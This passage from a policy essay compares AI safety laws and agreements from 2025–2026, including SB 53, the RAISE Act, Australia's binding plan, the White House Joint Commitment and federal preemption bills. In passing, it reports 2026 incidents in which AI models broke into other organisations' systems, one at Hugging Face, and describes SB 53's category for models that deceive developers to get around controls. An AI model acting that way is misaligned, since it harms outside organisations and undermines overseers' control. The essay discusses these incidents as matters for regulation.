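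California's weaker law, SB 53, may have led New York to weaken a stronger bill. The version of the RAISE Act that Salib defended required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum penalties fell to a tenth of those figures, and the main duties became publishing and reporting. This is the best evidence from the states for the entrenchment critique, though lobbying might have weakened the bill even without a Californian model. New York did go further on one point, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident where California generally gives them 15 days.

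The Carnegie Endowment says California's SB 53 inspired both the New York and Illinois laws, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which SB 53 lacks. This counts against the critics' claim that a modest law satisfies the demand for more. If it did, Illinois should have had little reason to go beyond SB 53.

Weak rules can be harder to pass than their supporters sometimes assume. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill much like SB 53, proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. It included public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate. If such laws mainly protected the industry from stricter ones, an administration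 friendly to the industry would have had reason to welcome this one, though it may have objected to any state law on principle. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

A strict law may not last either, and in Colorado a weaker one replaced it. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 with a duty of care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

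### From voluntary standards to a binding plan in Australia

Australia's policy changed direction twice in less than a year. In 2024 the government published a voluntary AI safety standard and proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses. In December 2025 it dropped the proposed guardrails and chose to rely mainly on existing law. In November 2026 it announced its binding rules for frontier developers.

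In December 2025, Australia's voluntary standard appeared to have taken the place of a law. Eleven months later, it looked like a first step towards one. The same standard can't explain both decisions. The reversal more likely came from the incidents of 2026, in which AI models got into other organisations' systems. The plan still needs legislation and a threshold to determine which companies it covers.

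Australia had also joined the 22 leaders who called for mandatory testing in September. The call was not binding, but unlike a company's voluntary pledge, it committed governments to the idea that testing should be compulsory. Earlier international pledges hadn't grown stricter. Companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as Salib recalls.

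### The White House accord and the Joint Commitment

The United States answered the incidents of 2026 with a voluntary agreement, which news reports called by two names. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows that both refer to one document, which President Trump posted as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" but which is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses the second name for the same signing. Counting them as two agreements would overstate how much the companies promised.

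Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring and makes sure people fix any problems;
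- an independent auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers includes a pass mark or a duty to publish what the auditor finds. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. But the agreement doesn't rule out a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

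The accord fits the theory that companies regulate themselves when a law looks likely. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems, and elections were five weeks away. Mark Zuckerberg said the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. He was openly trying to win acceptance, although he may also believe that the controls will work.

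Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, takes a more favourable view. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he calls the commitment a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though he says other questions remain unanswered. The commitment is not a law, but it may still have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A signatory that advertised controls it didn't have could therefore face a case.

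There is little sign that the accord reduced the demand for legislation in its first two months, when several members of Congress were asking for more. But the administration can now cite the accord in response, and no one knows yet how many legislators will accept that answer.

### Weak federal rules that override the states

A weak rule is most effective at preventing stronger ones when it makes them illegal. The AI Now Institute warned of this in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei had opposed the ban and proposed a federal transparency standard. The institute feared that legislators would accept such a standard as a sensible compromise and then forbid states to require anything more.

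Its example was facial recognition in Washington state. In 2019, as campaigners demanded bans on police use, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to saying they supported it. The state then passed a law with Microsoft's backing, which the institute describes as providing only for optional audits and consultation. That description is too harsh, because the law also generally made police get a warrant for continuous surveillance. The law also left local governments free to adopt stricter rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. The example is therefore better evidence that companies wanted to avoid strict rules than that they succeeded.

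Cigarette warnings are a clearer case. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require strong health warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress instead required a mild warning on packets in 1965, stopped the states from requiring a different one and kept warnings out of advertisements for several years. Congress later banned broadcast advertising from 1971, so the mild rule did not prevent all stronger ones. But the Supreme Court held in 1992 that a 1969 version of the law barred some smokers' claims that companies should have warned them better. A federal agency got authority over the product itself only in 2009.

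Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mostly tried to remove the rules without offering much in return. Broadband Breakfast and another of its articles, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), describe these steps:

| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
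| December 2025 | An executive order setting up a task force to sue states, and withholding some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | In force |
| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not a law |
| July 2026 | A proposed trade commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill | One sponsor is rewriting it |

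The FRONTIER Act came closest to what the AI Now Institute had warned about. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

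The bill's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had earlier circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

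On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the federal rules from a limit on state rules into a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state later required reports within 24 hours, a developer could argue under the July wording that the state's deadline was a forbidden new obligation. Under Trahan's revision, the state's deadline would stand.

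Technology companies reasonably complain that a federal floor leaves them with as many different state rules as before. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), their trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimates that overriding state laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. This is one of the few attempts to put a dollar figure on how much state rules slow the spread of AI, but it depends on the association's own assumptions. Most of the 131 laws presumably have nothing to do with frontier safety, so the estimate is also of little use for judging the cost of SB 53.

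Alan Butler of EPIC told the same panel as Fiefia that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. A single national standard set that way would not be weak. Neither he nor Fiefia expected Congress to pass such a law within a year.

### Incidents, elections and earlier rules

When a strict law follows a weak one, the weak law may not have contributed to it, because something else may have caused both. For AI, the main alternative explanation is the series of incidents in 2026.

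| Stricter rule | Earlier weaker rule | Did the 2026 incidents come first? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, September 2025 | Company frameworks | No |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | SB 53 | No |
| Australia's plan, November 2026 | A voluntary standard | Yes |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | State laws and the White House accord | Yes |

Legislators passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the incidents happened, so the incidents can't explain either law. Both were based on warnings, existing company practice and a failed Californian bill. The incidents better explain Australia's plan. In Illinois, imitation can explain what SB 315 shares with SB 53, but not the audits that SB 315 adds.

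Trahan's revision also followed an election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may no longer need his agreement. In terms of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, the election made it easier to campaign for a law, so companies would have to offer more to prevent one.

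Every government learned of the same incidents at about the same time, which allows a rough test. If weak laws make strong ones more likely, governments that already had a weak law should have reacted most strongly. So far they haven't. In September 2026 California signed SB 813, which set up a voluntary system of auditors, while Australia, which had no frontier law, announced binding rules. But SB 813 had been in progress since 2025, and California's legislative year ended in August, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The 2027 sessions will be a fairer test.

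American drug law shows how a weak rule and a later disaster can together lead to a stronger rule. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 did not require companies to test medicines before sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize it only because it was mislabelled as an "elixir", which meant a medicine containing alcohol. Inspectors whose jobs the 1906 law had created tracked down most of the supply, and their report made the law's gaps obvious. A stricter bill, stuck in Congress since 1933, passed in 1938 and required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

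That law was fairly weak too, because a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless officials objected. But it allowed Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, to keep thalidomide off the American market while the drug was causing severe birth defects elsewhere. In 1962 Congress required official approval before sale and proof that a drug worked. Neither advance would have been likely without a disaster, but because of the earlier laws, there were already people who knew what changes to ask for.

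SB 53 could do the same for AI if its reporting duty brings the right incidents to officials' attention. Under the law, several kinds of incident count as critical only if somebody is killed or injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but generally not when this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so a developer might reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the incident. The Carnegie Endowment wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and a broader definition of critical incidents would be an easy place to start.
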